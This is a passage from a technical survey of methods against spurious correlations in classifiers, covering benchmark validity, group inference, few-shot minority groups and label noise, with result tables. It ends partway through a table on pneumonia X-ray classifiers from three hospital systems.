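Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced SpuCo, a benchmark and software package, in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*. In a later version of the paper, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, they trained over 5,000 models to test eight correction methods on five image datasets.

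JTT and similar methods assume that a network learns the spurious attribute first. To test this assumption, Joshi and colleagues built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun. It has four classes of scene, and each class appears with one category of object, added by an image generator, in 98.5% of its images. Recreational scenes, for example, usually contain sports equipment. In one version the equipment is always a golf ball, which a network learns quickly. In the other it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn.

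| Worst-group accuracy | Attribute learned early | Attribute learned later |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 66.0% | 67.6% |

JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups, while group balancing, Group DRO and PDE use the true labels. On average, the methods that use true labels score 0.3 points higher when the network learns the spurious attribute early and 6.4 points higher when it learns it later. Joshi and colleagues found that the inferred groups put more minority examples in the majority when the attribute is learned later, because the early model already relies partly on the core feature. This hurts only JTT and SPARE. EIIL, which searches for the grouping to which the model is most sensitive, does slightly better on the later-learned attribute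 than on the early one, and slightly outperforms Group DRO on it.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy also widens as the number of groups grows. Across the eight correction methods, it averages about 5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups each, 13 on two datasets with eight groups, and 15 on the slower version of SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

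Some of the gap also comes from taking the lowest of many noisy scores. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group. If a model were exactly 75% accurate on all 16 groups, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 5 points below 75% on average. On Waterbirds, which has only four groups and more test images in each, the effect is about 1 point.

UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but UrbanCars has two classes and SpuCoAnimals has four. Across methods, worst-group accuracy was almost unrelated to average accuracy on UrbanCars, but on SpuCoAnimals, methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have clearly lower average accuracy. Joshi and colleagues think that the choice of which minority examples to repeat matters more when there are more classes, since some of these examples represent their class poorly.

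Group balancing outperformed Group DRO on four of the five datasets and was 0.8 points behind on CelebA. Tuning mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. Within the recommended ranges, the worst hyperparameters gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best ones gave. On UrbanCars, which has more than one spurious attribute, trying 16 combinations per method improved on previously published results by 23% on average. Methods that infer groups need about 100 times as much computation to tune, because every combination requires a new inference step and a new training run. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated strongly with the final result, so checking them against a small labelled validation set is a way to choose settings with less computation.

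### Benchmarks that disagree

A ranking of methods is most useful if it stays the same across datasets. Bell and colleagues compared worst-group accuracies between pairs of benchmarks in the published SubpopBench results and found that the rankings often changed. Accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, which contains images of 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six contexts such as grass or dim light. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

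That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because DFR's rank on NICO++ depends on the setting and the NICO++ scores are noisy. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, DFR has the highest score on both datasets. The 17,483 NICO++ test images fall into as many as 360 groups, an average of about 49 images per group. For a true accuracy of 35%, a score on 49 images has a standard error of about 7 points, while the standard deviation between methods is only 5.8. Three SubpopBench methods scored exactly 33.3% or 25.0% with every random seed, which suggests the worst group is even smaller. Still, noise on NICO++ can't explain why Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly, and Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results.

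They propose three tests of whether a benchmark is a valid measure of methods against spurious correlations:

1. **ERM failure.** An ERM model's accuracy should differ between groups.
2. **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
3. **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

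The third test needs a measure of similarity. For this, Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with the groups reweighted to count equally, and compare them on the worst test group:

K = log [ P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model) ]

P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels. K is high when discouraging the use of the spurious attribute helps a lot, and near zero or negative when it doesn't. For Waterbirds, K is 1.32. If this is an average per example, as its size suggests, the reweighted model assigns the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the ERM model assigns, for example 75% instead of 20%.

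Unlike mutual information, K depends on how easily a network can learn each feature. CelebA has a much weaker correlation than Waterbirds by mutual information but a higher K, at 2.39. K rose when Bell and colleagues modified the data to strengthen the correlation, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, also had a K of 1.32.

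Another of their datasets, Animals vs. Plants, suggests that class imbalance has only a small effect on K, even though weighting the groups equally also balances the classes. It has exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a network can hardly detect, and its K is only 0.22.

The table gives the results of the three tests for eight benchmarks. The last column shows how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so a higher value is better.

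| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy over groups | Spread of methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
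| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet photographs for testing reliance on backgrounds, fails all three tests. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. MultiNLI's result is the least secure because CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the set, so MultiNLI's score must rest mainly on comparisons with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K values from image and language networks aren't comparable. Still, the result fits the earlier objection that negation words are part of the task.

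Classifier retraining, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO were the most consistent methods, with high median worst-group accuracy and little variation between benchmarks. They all give rare classes or groups more influence than ERM does.

### Choosing a method by the closest K

Bell and colleagues turn K into a recipe for a developer with a new dataset:

1. Train an ERM model and a reweighted model on the new dataset, and compute K.
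2. Find the valid benchmark with the closest K.
3. Use the method that did best on that benchmark.

For example, if Waterbirds were the new dataset, its closest match would be Citybirds. Reweighting is the best method on Citybirds, and on Waterbirds it reaches 86.7%. The usual choice, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, is Group DRO, which reaches 84.8%. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks selects resampling instead, which reaches 85.6%. Bell and colleagues repeated this for eight datasets:

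| Treated as new | Group DRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark and its best method | Result of the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | CheXpert, class-balanced loss | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | Citybirds, reweighting | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | Colored MNIST, LISA | 72.31% |
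| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | MetaShift, resampling | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | Citybirds, reweighting | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | NICO++, focal loss | 59.25% |

The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie on NICO++, where it also chose resampling. On the other four of these, it beat the better alternative by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On MetaShift it lost to resampling by 7.7 points. As a result, always using resampling gives a slightly higher average over the eight datasets (72.3%) than the recipe (71.8%) or Group DRO (71.5%).

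The MetaShift failure shows how few benchmarks are available for matching. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and its closest valid benchmark is Colored MNIST (handwritten digits with color as the spurious attribute), at 0.80. NICO++, at −0.47, is almost as close and would have led to a different method. The success on Waterbirds is also a weak test, because its closest match is a deliberate copy of it.

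Dollar Street is the dataset in the table most like a real project. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world, sorted here into 42 classes, with geographic regions as the groups. Vision models do notably worse on homes outside the West. The recipe improved on the usual choice by only 0.6 points. K is low on this dataset, and Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations may not be the main reason for the regional gap. They question whether methods designed for spurious correlations are the right approach there. This may be the most useful application of K, because a low value is a reason to look for other causes before trying more methods.

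The recipe also has a practical problem, because K requires group labels both to train the reweighted model and to find the worst test group. Randomly changing some labels made K worse at detecting the correlation. A developer who has computed K has already trained a reweighted model, which is one of the four steady methods, and can compare its worst-group accuracy directly with ERM's.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

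Simple balancing also does well in later comparisons on other kinds of data. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied text from two sources, such as clinical notes from different places. In the training data, positive examples were about four times as common in one source as in the other, so a model could use the style of the source to guess the label. Tan and colleagues reversed this ratio in the test data. They tuned each method with 16 combinations of settings and repeated the best with five seeds.

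On three datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 65% for downsampling, 64% for upsampling, 62% for LISA, 60% for DFR, 58% for JTT, and 57% for both Group DRO and ERM. LISA trains on mixtures of selected examples and, like DFR, uses balanced sampling. These scores aren't directly comparable with others because they change when only the link between source and label changes, so the groups are probably the sources alone rather than combinations of source and label.

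Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on data resembling the training set did not predict worst-group accuracy after the reversal. They recommend a stress test instead, in which the developer resamples the test data to make the correlation weaker, absent or reversed. Accuracy changed almost linearly with the correlation, so a developer can use the trend to estimate performance in other conditions. The developer needs to know each example's source but does not have to do any new training.

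*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares oversampling of rare groups with methods that separate disease information from the spurious attribute inside the network. The training data were chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, and the test data reversed this link. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. ERM scored 46%, oversampling 84%, and the best combination of oversampling and separation 85%.

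The combined method had a larger advantage on eye scans with an artificial image defect as the spurious attribute, where it reached 98% against 90% for oversampling alone. The method combines oversampling with a penalty on the distance correlation, a measure of dependence, between the two parts of the network's features. Without oversampling, the same penalty reached only 49% on the X-rays. Müller and Berens ran all these experiments on a single older graphics card, with a small network and no pretraining.

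A comparison that uses a shared protocol isn't necessarily independent. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tunes its baselines with the SubpopBench search and finds that its own method performs best on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and Colored MNIST. All the methods it compares use group labels for model selection. Gourabathina and colleagues object that such evaluations assume the validation set covers every relevant group.

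The concern about benchmark validity also applies beyond group benchmarks, to datasets that test models under new conditions. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited these datasets and found that on most of them, models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on the new data. This pattern should disappear if relying on spurious features lowers accuracy under the new conditions, so they conclude that most of these datasets don't test for that reliance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that averaging over a mixed test set can create the same pattern and hide failures on part of the set.

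### Using a ranking on a new dataset

Rankings are more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing the best method. Resampling, reweighting and refitting the last layer on balanced data do well in comparisons on photographs, text and X-rays, so they are reasonable to try first. Their order changes with the dataset, and the differences between them are often a point or less.

A new project usually can't measure such differences either. If it has 100 test examples from its rarest group, and one model is right and the other wrong on 10 of them, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points. That is five times the recipe's gain over Group DRO on Dollar Street. Trying a fourth or fifth similar method is therefore unlikely to give a clear answer, but properly tuning ERM and one balanced model can change the result by tens of points.

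The kind of shift is a better guide for choosing a method than average rank. If rare classes are the main problem, class balancing may bring most of the gain without group labels, as it did on CheXpert. If the rare group lies within a class, as on CelebA, group labels can help more than a change of method. If an attribute value is missing from the training data, the SubpopBench results give little reason to expect any of these methods to beat ERM, so collecting examples is a better use of effort. Delzer and Bender test the harder case in which there are only a few minority examples.

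## Experiments with few minority examples and missing group labels

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods on datasets with only eight training images in each minority group. Each dataset had 800 images for training and 200 for validation, and only two of the validation images came from each minority group. They used five datasets with two classes each:

- **Squares:** synthetic images of a small red square. The task is to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
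- **Smiling:** CelebA faces, smiling or not, with an added watermark whose boldness is the spurious attribute.
- **Blond:** CelebA faces, blond or not, with gender as the spurious attribute.
- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The images come from two hospitals, and each hospital's images have their own color cast.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of ovarian follicles at an early or a growing stage. The layers of cells define the stage, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so size is the spurious attribute.

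The first four datasets each have two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has that class's typical value of the attribute, which leaves two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, only one class is skewed, so there is one minority group. For Follicles, Delzer and Bender instead used all 1,507 images with their natural correlation, and the smallest group has 93 training images.

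In each of these nine cases, they first trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, with ERM and without pretraining. On the symmetric tissue images, this network was 99.0% accurate on the validation set but only 55.3% accurate on a test set with groups of equal size, where guessing scores 50%.

### Correction methods based on explanations

Besides DFR and Group DRO, Delzer and Bender tested three methods that use techniques for explaining a network's decisions. Two of them, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for the direction v in the network's features that represents the spurious attribute. The simplest way is to take images of one class and subtract the average features of those without the attribute from the average features of those with it. P-ClArC scales v to length 1 and replaces each image's features a with

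a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where z is the average of the images without the attribute. All images then look the same along v, so later layers can't use that direction. RR-ClArC leaves the features alone and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along v.

The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new minority examples:

1. Train an image generator on the same skewed data.
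2. For each image, generate four versions with small changes that flip the classifier's prediction.
3. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, for the true class of each new image.
4. If the true class has not changed, add the image to the data with its original label. Discard the others.
5. Refit the classifier's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

For example, if a bolder watermark alone changes the prediction to "smiling", the new image shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, which is a minority example.

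### Results with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender mainly report average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four group accuracies. By this measure, CFKD ranked first in six of the nine cases and second in two. Its largest gain was on the symmetric squares, from 51.1% to 94.5%. On the asymmetric hair images, CFKD raised the average from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method gained more than 2.4 points.

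DFR raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 63.2% on the symmetric tissue images and from 72.5% to 82.7% on follicles. It hardly helped on symmetric hair images (72.7% to 73.1%), and it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on asymmetric smiling faces. Group DRO reached 72.6% on the symmetric tissue images and 79.2% on follicles.

The table gives each method's mean gain over the uncorrected network, in points of average group accuracy. It separates the medical images from the rest because the ranking of methods looks much less clear on them.

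| Method | Squares and faces (six cases) | Medical images (three cases) |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Group DRO | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| P-ClArC | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.9 | 11.0 |
| CFKD | 23.3 | 11.6 |

CFKD changed nothing on the asymmetric tissue images, where DFR was best at 81.8%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because judging whether an edited tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge. CFKD also did not have the best worst-group accuracy in any of the three medical cases. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

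DFR was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its developers recommend using held-out data, but Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 of the training images, eight per group, so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the refit changed little. On follicles the balanced set had 372 images and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, which probably explains the larger gain. These results are a good argument against running DFR on data the network has already fitted, but they are weaker evidence of how DFR would do with eight held-out images per group.

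CFKD used information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was an oracle model that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with equal groups. A real project would need a person instead, who would have to judge about 4,000 images, four new ones for each of the 1,000 originals. Labeling the originals by group would take 1,000 judgments, but the annotator would have to know the spurious attribute first. CFKD also required the most computation of the five methods.

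Bender helped introduce CFKD in 2023, and Bender and the coauthor of this comparison also worked together on a 2025 paper about it. They trained only one starting network per dataset and report no error bars. They in effect repeated one experiment by accident when they replaced the true group labels for the symmetric squares with nearly identical ones. RR-ClArC's result rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, which gives an idea of the noise. CFKD's lead of 1.2 points over DFR on follicles, measured on about 150 test images, is therefore very weak evidence that CFKD is better.

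### Choosing a model with two validation images

Much of this noise comes from model selection. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for every method except CFKD by average group accuracy on the validation set. In a symmetric dataset, each minority group has two validation images and each majority group has 98. Misclassifying one minority image therefore lowers the average by 12.5 points, as much as misclassifying 49 images from one majority group.

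A bad model whose true accuracy on a group is 30% has a 9% chance of getting two images from that group right. With 20 such models whose results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 85%. Models from one hyperparameter search are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it still rises as the search gets larger.

P-ClArC requires choosing the layer at which to remove the attribute. On the asymmetric hair images, the first layer looked best on validation data, but the sixth was best on test data. On follicles, the chosen version scored 76.6%, and changing only how it computed the direction v would have given 81.1%. Delzer and Bender suggest that Group DRO gave steadier results partly because they had so few settings to tune for it. With very few minority examples, it may be safer to try only a handful of settings.

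The usual formula for a 95% margin of error shows how many examples a reliable estimate needs. To measure an accuracy p to within a margin d, the group needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

examples. For p = 0.9 and d = 0.03, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009 = 384. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample with 384 of its members has about 38,400 examples, and someone has to check all of them if the groups are unknown.

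A less precise estimate needs far fewer examples. A margin of 6 points needs 96 examples of the group, and a margin of 10 points needs 35. Collecting those 35 takes about 3,500 random examples. They are enough to notice that accuracy on the group is 60% when it is 95% on the rest of the data, but not to choose between two correction methods that differ by 2 points.

### Inferring groups from explanations

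Without group labels, a developer can try to infer them from the model's own behavior. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) assumes that a network which uses a background for some images and the object for others will have different explanations for the two kinds. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image. A standard method divides the network's output score among the units of the layer below, in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels.
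2. Measure the similarity of each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), and keep only the links between close neighbors.
3. Use the eigenvectors of the resulting similarity matrix, after normalizing it, to describe each heatmap with a few numbers.
4. Cluster these descriptions, and have a person inspect the clusters and decide which ones reflect a spurious attribute.

Developers can also use the relevance of units in a deeper layer, where features that overlap in the image may be easier to separate.

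Delzer and Bender tried to replace the true group labels with labels from SpRAy, but these were usable in only five of the nine cases. On the squares, the labels were almost perfect. On the symmetric smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to one minority group, six of them correctly, and 12 to the other, seven of them correctly. It never separated blond men from blond women.

Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size. Delzer and Bender instead plotted the descriptions in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand, after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious attribute could have found the same clusters.

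SpRAy sometimes found a pattern other than the one being studied. It grouped together tissue images that had a black bar across them instead of separating the hospitals, and it often clustered hair images by background color. These may be real spurious correlations that a developer would want to know about, but the data had no labels for checking them.

Errors in the inferred labels reduced the benefit of most corrections. On follicles, DFR fell from 82.7% with true labels to 76.1% with inferred labels, and Group DRO fell from 79.2% to 73.5%. RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC rose from 76.6% to 78.3%, which Delzer and Bender attribute to the unreliable model selection.

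### Inferring groups from features and errors

Two other methods train with clusters as groups. GEORGE clusters an ERM model's features, and ExMap clusters its heatmaps. In the results that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* collects from earlier papers, GEORGE has a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. ExMap reaches 92.5% and 84.4%. Clustering heatmaps can thus work well on the standard benchmarks, which have many more minority examples than the ten per group that SpRAy had.

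*Discovering Latent Groups* (June 2026) also introduces a method called the neural classification tree. After a first round of training, the method splits each class into an easy branch, with the examples the network got right, and a hard branch, with those it got wrong. It then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class, and can split the branches again. At test time, the predicted branch gives both a class and a guess about the group. A developer can inspect the branches, which isn't possible with a method that uses the errors only as training weights.

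The idea depends on the first model's errors being mostly minority examples. If the spurious attribute matches the label in a share ρ of the data, and the first model follows the attribute except in a share ε of cases, the minority's share of the errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / (ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ))

For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and an assumed ε of 0.02, the formula gives 72%. That is optimistic, since minority examples made up at most about half of the error set that Just Train Twice found there. The formula leaves out the tendency to misclassify the rarer class regardless of background.

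In the experiments, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men. These figures measure how much of each group a branch contains, not how pure the branch is. About 26% of blond women were outside their easy branch. At that rate, the hard branch for blond people in the CelebA training set could contain up to 5,900 women and about 1,000 men. The paper warns that a large group with a low rate of misrouting can outnumber the minority in a hard branch.

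The tree still reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without group labels for training or model selection. On a version of a handwritten digit dataset where one digit was rare, it scored 93.7%, about the same as ERM at 93.9%. The method helps little when the minority examples are easy to learn, because the first model then makes few errors on them.

Wang and colleagues infer groups from how similar an example is to each class's prototype, which is the average of the features of that class's training examples. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. They split the data at the median margin, expecting minority examples to fall in the lower half, and train the network to perform equally well on both halves. The lower half is a very rough guess at the minority. Only 5% of Waterbirds contradicts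 the correlation, so at most 10% of the lower half can be minority examples.

Taking the margins from the network being trained, instead of from a separate fixed network, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.0% to 78.9%. Refitting the last layer on group-labelled validation data greatly reduces such differences. Here, it brought accuracy to 90.6% with margins from the fixed network and 90.3% with margins from the network being trained. A project with enough group labels for this refit may gain nothing more from a better way to infer the training groups.

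### Wrong labels look like minority examples

Methods that select examples with errors or high losses also select mislabelled examples. If 10% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, there would be about 480 mislabelled images, twice as many as the 240 minority images.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tested this by flipping training labels at random. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, the worst-group accuracy of automatic feature reweighting (AFR) fell from 88.3% to 52.9%. Group DRO, which uses true group labels but also gives more weight to groups with high losses, fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

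The paper's own method, POTER, compares the features of the training images with those of minority images in a small, correctly labelled validation set, instead of using losses. It does this with optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. Each training image i gets a score fᵢ for how much that total would rise if the image counted more, and its training weight is proportional to e^(−fᵢ/τ), where τ controls how uneven the weights are. POTER compares images only within a class, since otherwise a landbird over water might match a waterbird over water.

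A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the waterbirds on land in the validation set, so it gets a low weight. With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER reached 85.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% on the original labels. When 60% of the labels in the minority groups were wrong and all others were correct, it reached 78.3%. A method that corrects labels using an image's nearest neighbors fell to 7.5% in that test.

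POTER's robustness comes from the validation set, which needs group labels and correct class labels. For a project without these labels, the results are mainly a reason to check a sample of the examples a model gets wrong, and count how many are mislabelled, before giving such examples extra weight.

### Model selection without group labels

In the SubpopBench experiments, selecting models by worst-class accuracy worked almost as well as selecting them by worst-group accuracy. How well this substitute works depends on the validation set. Suppose a model classifies 98% of waterbirds on water correctly but only 40% of waterbirds on land. In the usual Waterbirds validation set, half the waterbirds are on land, so the class accuracy is 69% and the problem is obvious. In a validation set as skewed as the training set, only 5% of the waterbirds are on land, so the class accuracy is 95% and the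 problem is easy to miss.

Worst-class accuracy therefore works best when the class is rare as a whole or the validation data are better balanced than the training data. In CelebA, men make up only about 6% of blond people, which may be why worst-class accuracy was less reliable there.

The neural classification tree instead estimates worst-group accuracy from its own branches, using the lowest validation accuracy among the branches of the first split. It stops splitting when this estimate falls more than 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) below its best value p, where n is the number of examples in the worst branch. If p is 90% and n is 20, the estimate can fall 13 points before splitting stops, so a real decline in a small branch can go unnoticed. The estimate followed true worst-group accuracy closely on the paper's benchmarks, but it depends on the branches matching the groups.

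CFKD has a third substitute, feedback accuracy, which is the share of generated images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A low value means the classifier's prediction can still be changed by altering something other than the core feature. Feedback accuracy needs no minority examples, but the teacher has to judge new images for each model being compared.

### A low-rank correction tested with incomplete groups

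Gourabathina and colleagues, whose proof about omitted groups appears in the section on theory, also propose a method for projects that don't know all the relevant groups. It is called MARLA, and it starts like AFR:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set, and weight the other 20% as AFR does, but without the adjustment for class size.
2. Compute the covariance of the features with these weights, and keep the k directions with the most variance as the columns of a matrix V.
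3. Add a correction to the network's class scores f(x), using only those directions:

new scores = f(x) + AᵀVᵀe(x)

Here e(x) is the vector of features, and A is a matrix with k rows and one column per class. Only A is trainable, and it starts at zero, so training starts from the unchanged ERM model. The correction is "low-rank" because it can use only k directions. With k = 10 and two classes, it has 20 weights, compared with 4,096 for a new last layer on a ResNet-50. Having so few weights limits how far the method can overfit a few minority examples.

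In an ablation, Gourabathina and colleagues fine-tuned the whole last layer instead. Worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on the chest X-rays of CheXpert. They also tested the weights on synthetic data in which each minority group needed its own direction. When they used the weights to choose the directions, the correction worked once the number of directions, k, reached the number of minority groups. The correction never helped when they chose directions by ordinary variance, because those directions mostly described the majority.

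MARLA was tested on seven datasets with three levels of knowledge about group attributes. With no knowledge, the settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, one attribute, such as age, was known, and accuracy was measured on all groups, including those that combine it with an unknown attribute. With full knowledge, worst-group accuracy over all groups was used.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on the two clinical datasets, GRACE (heart patients) and MIMIC-IV (intensive-care records). CVaR DRO is related to Group DRO, but it minimizes the loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss, so it doesn't need group labels for training.

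| Method | GRACE, none | GRACE, age known | GRACE, full | MIMIC-IV, none | MIMIC-IV, race known | MIMIC-IV, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| JTT | 67.2% | 86.4% | 90.2% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 71.9% |
| AFR | 52.7% | 84.0% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| CVaR DRO | 88.7% | 47.5% | 88.9% | 38.3% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 78.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% |

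Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets and was within a point of the best on the other two. On GRACE, all 13 of the other correction methods that used no group labels scored below ERM, and on MIMIC-IV seven of them did.

Some of these failures are too large to be explained by minority groups. AFR's *average* accuracy on GRACE was 58.5%, compared with 95.1% for ERM, so a developer would notice the problem immediately. CVaR DRO did about 41 points worse on GRACE with age known than with no group information, and it is hard to see how knowing age could itself cause that. Gourabathina and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, and unstable training or selection may explain much of the poor performance. Plain ERM is still a necessary comparison in a new project, since many corrections made the result worse.

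With partial knowledge, MARLA was best in six of nine tests, all except the two on CheXpert and one of the three on CivilComments. With full knowledge, it was no longer clearly ahead. It reached 85.0% on CelebA, against 89.4% for GIC, a method that infers groups, and 69.6% on MultiNLI, against 73.4% for AFR. Full group labels raised MARLA's results by only 0.8 points on average over the seven datasets. For this method, at least, worst-class accuracy was a good enough guide, though the standard Waterbirds validation set makes that easier.

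Like every method that relies on low-confidence predictions, MARLA is vulnerable to wrong labels. On a version of Colored MNIST in which 25% of the labels are wrong, *Optimal Transport Reweighting* reports 56.0% for MARLA (under its earlier name, LEIA) and 72.5% for POTER. MARLA also can't help if the 20% of the data used for the correction has no examples of the failing group.

### Combinations missing from the training data

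Group DRO can't correct for a combination of label and attribute that never occurs in the training data, and DFR needs held-out examples of it.

The other options depend on which combinations of class and attribute are missing. Suppose that cows appear on both grass and sand, but every camel stands on sand. The cow images are enough to find the direction in the network's features that separates grass from sand, and P-ClArC can remove it for both animals. P-ClArC was designed for this situation, in which one class contains the attribute and the other never does. It works only if the direction represents the background in the same way for camels as for cows and doesn't overlap with features of the animals.

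If all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, no class shows both kinds of ground, and this approach fails too. The information then has to come from outside the dataset, for example from a person who knows what a camel is. CFKD gets it from a teacher. Delzer and Bender cite the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, in which it reduced reliance on a spurious attribute even when the minority groups were empty. They did not repeat that test. The method also needs a generator that can produce a convincing camel on grass without having been trained on one.

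Missing groups are also a problem for validation, because nobody can measure accuracy on a group without examples of it. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* calls groups that are entirely missing from validation an open challenge. Measuring a group's accuracy with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes only about 35 examples, so collecting or taking a few dozen photos of camels on grass may be easier than finding a method that works without them.

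## Studies of spurious correlations that arose naturally

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the spurious correlation or knew about it before they trained a model. The studies below start from ordinary data in which someone noticed a suspicious pattern. Many come from medicine, because hospitals record where they took each image and radiologists can later check what it shows.

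### Pneumonia classifiers that recognize the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

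They trained a DenseNet-121, an image network common in radiology, on each of the two larger collections and on both together. The table gives the AUROC on new images, which is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the network scores the ill patient higher.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
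| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

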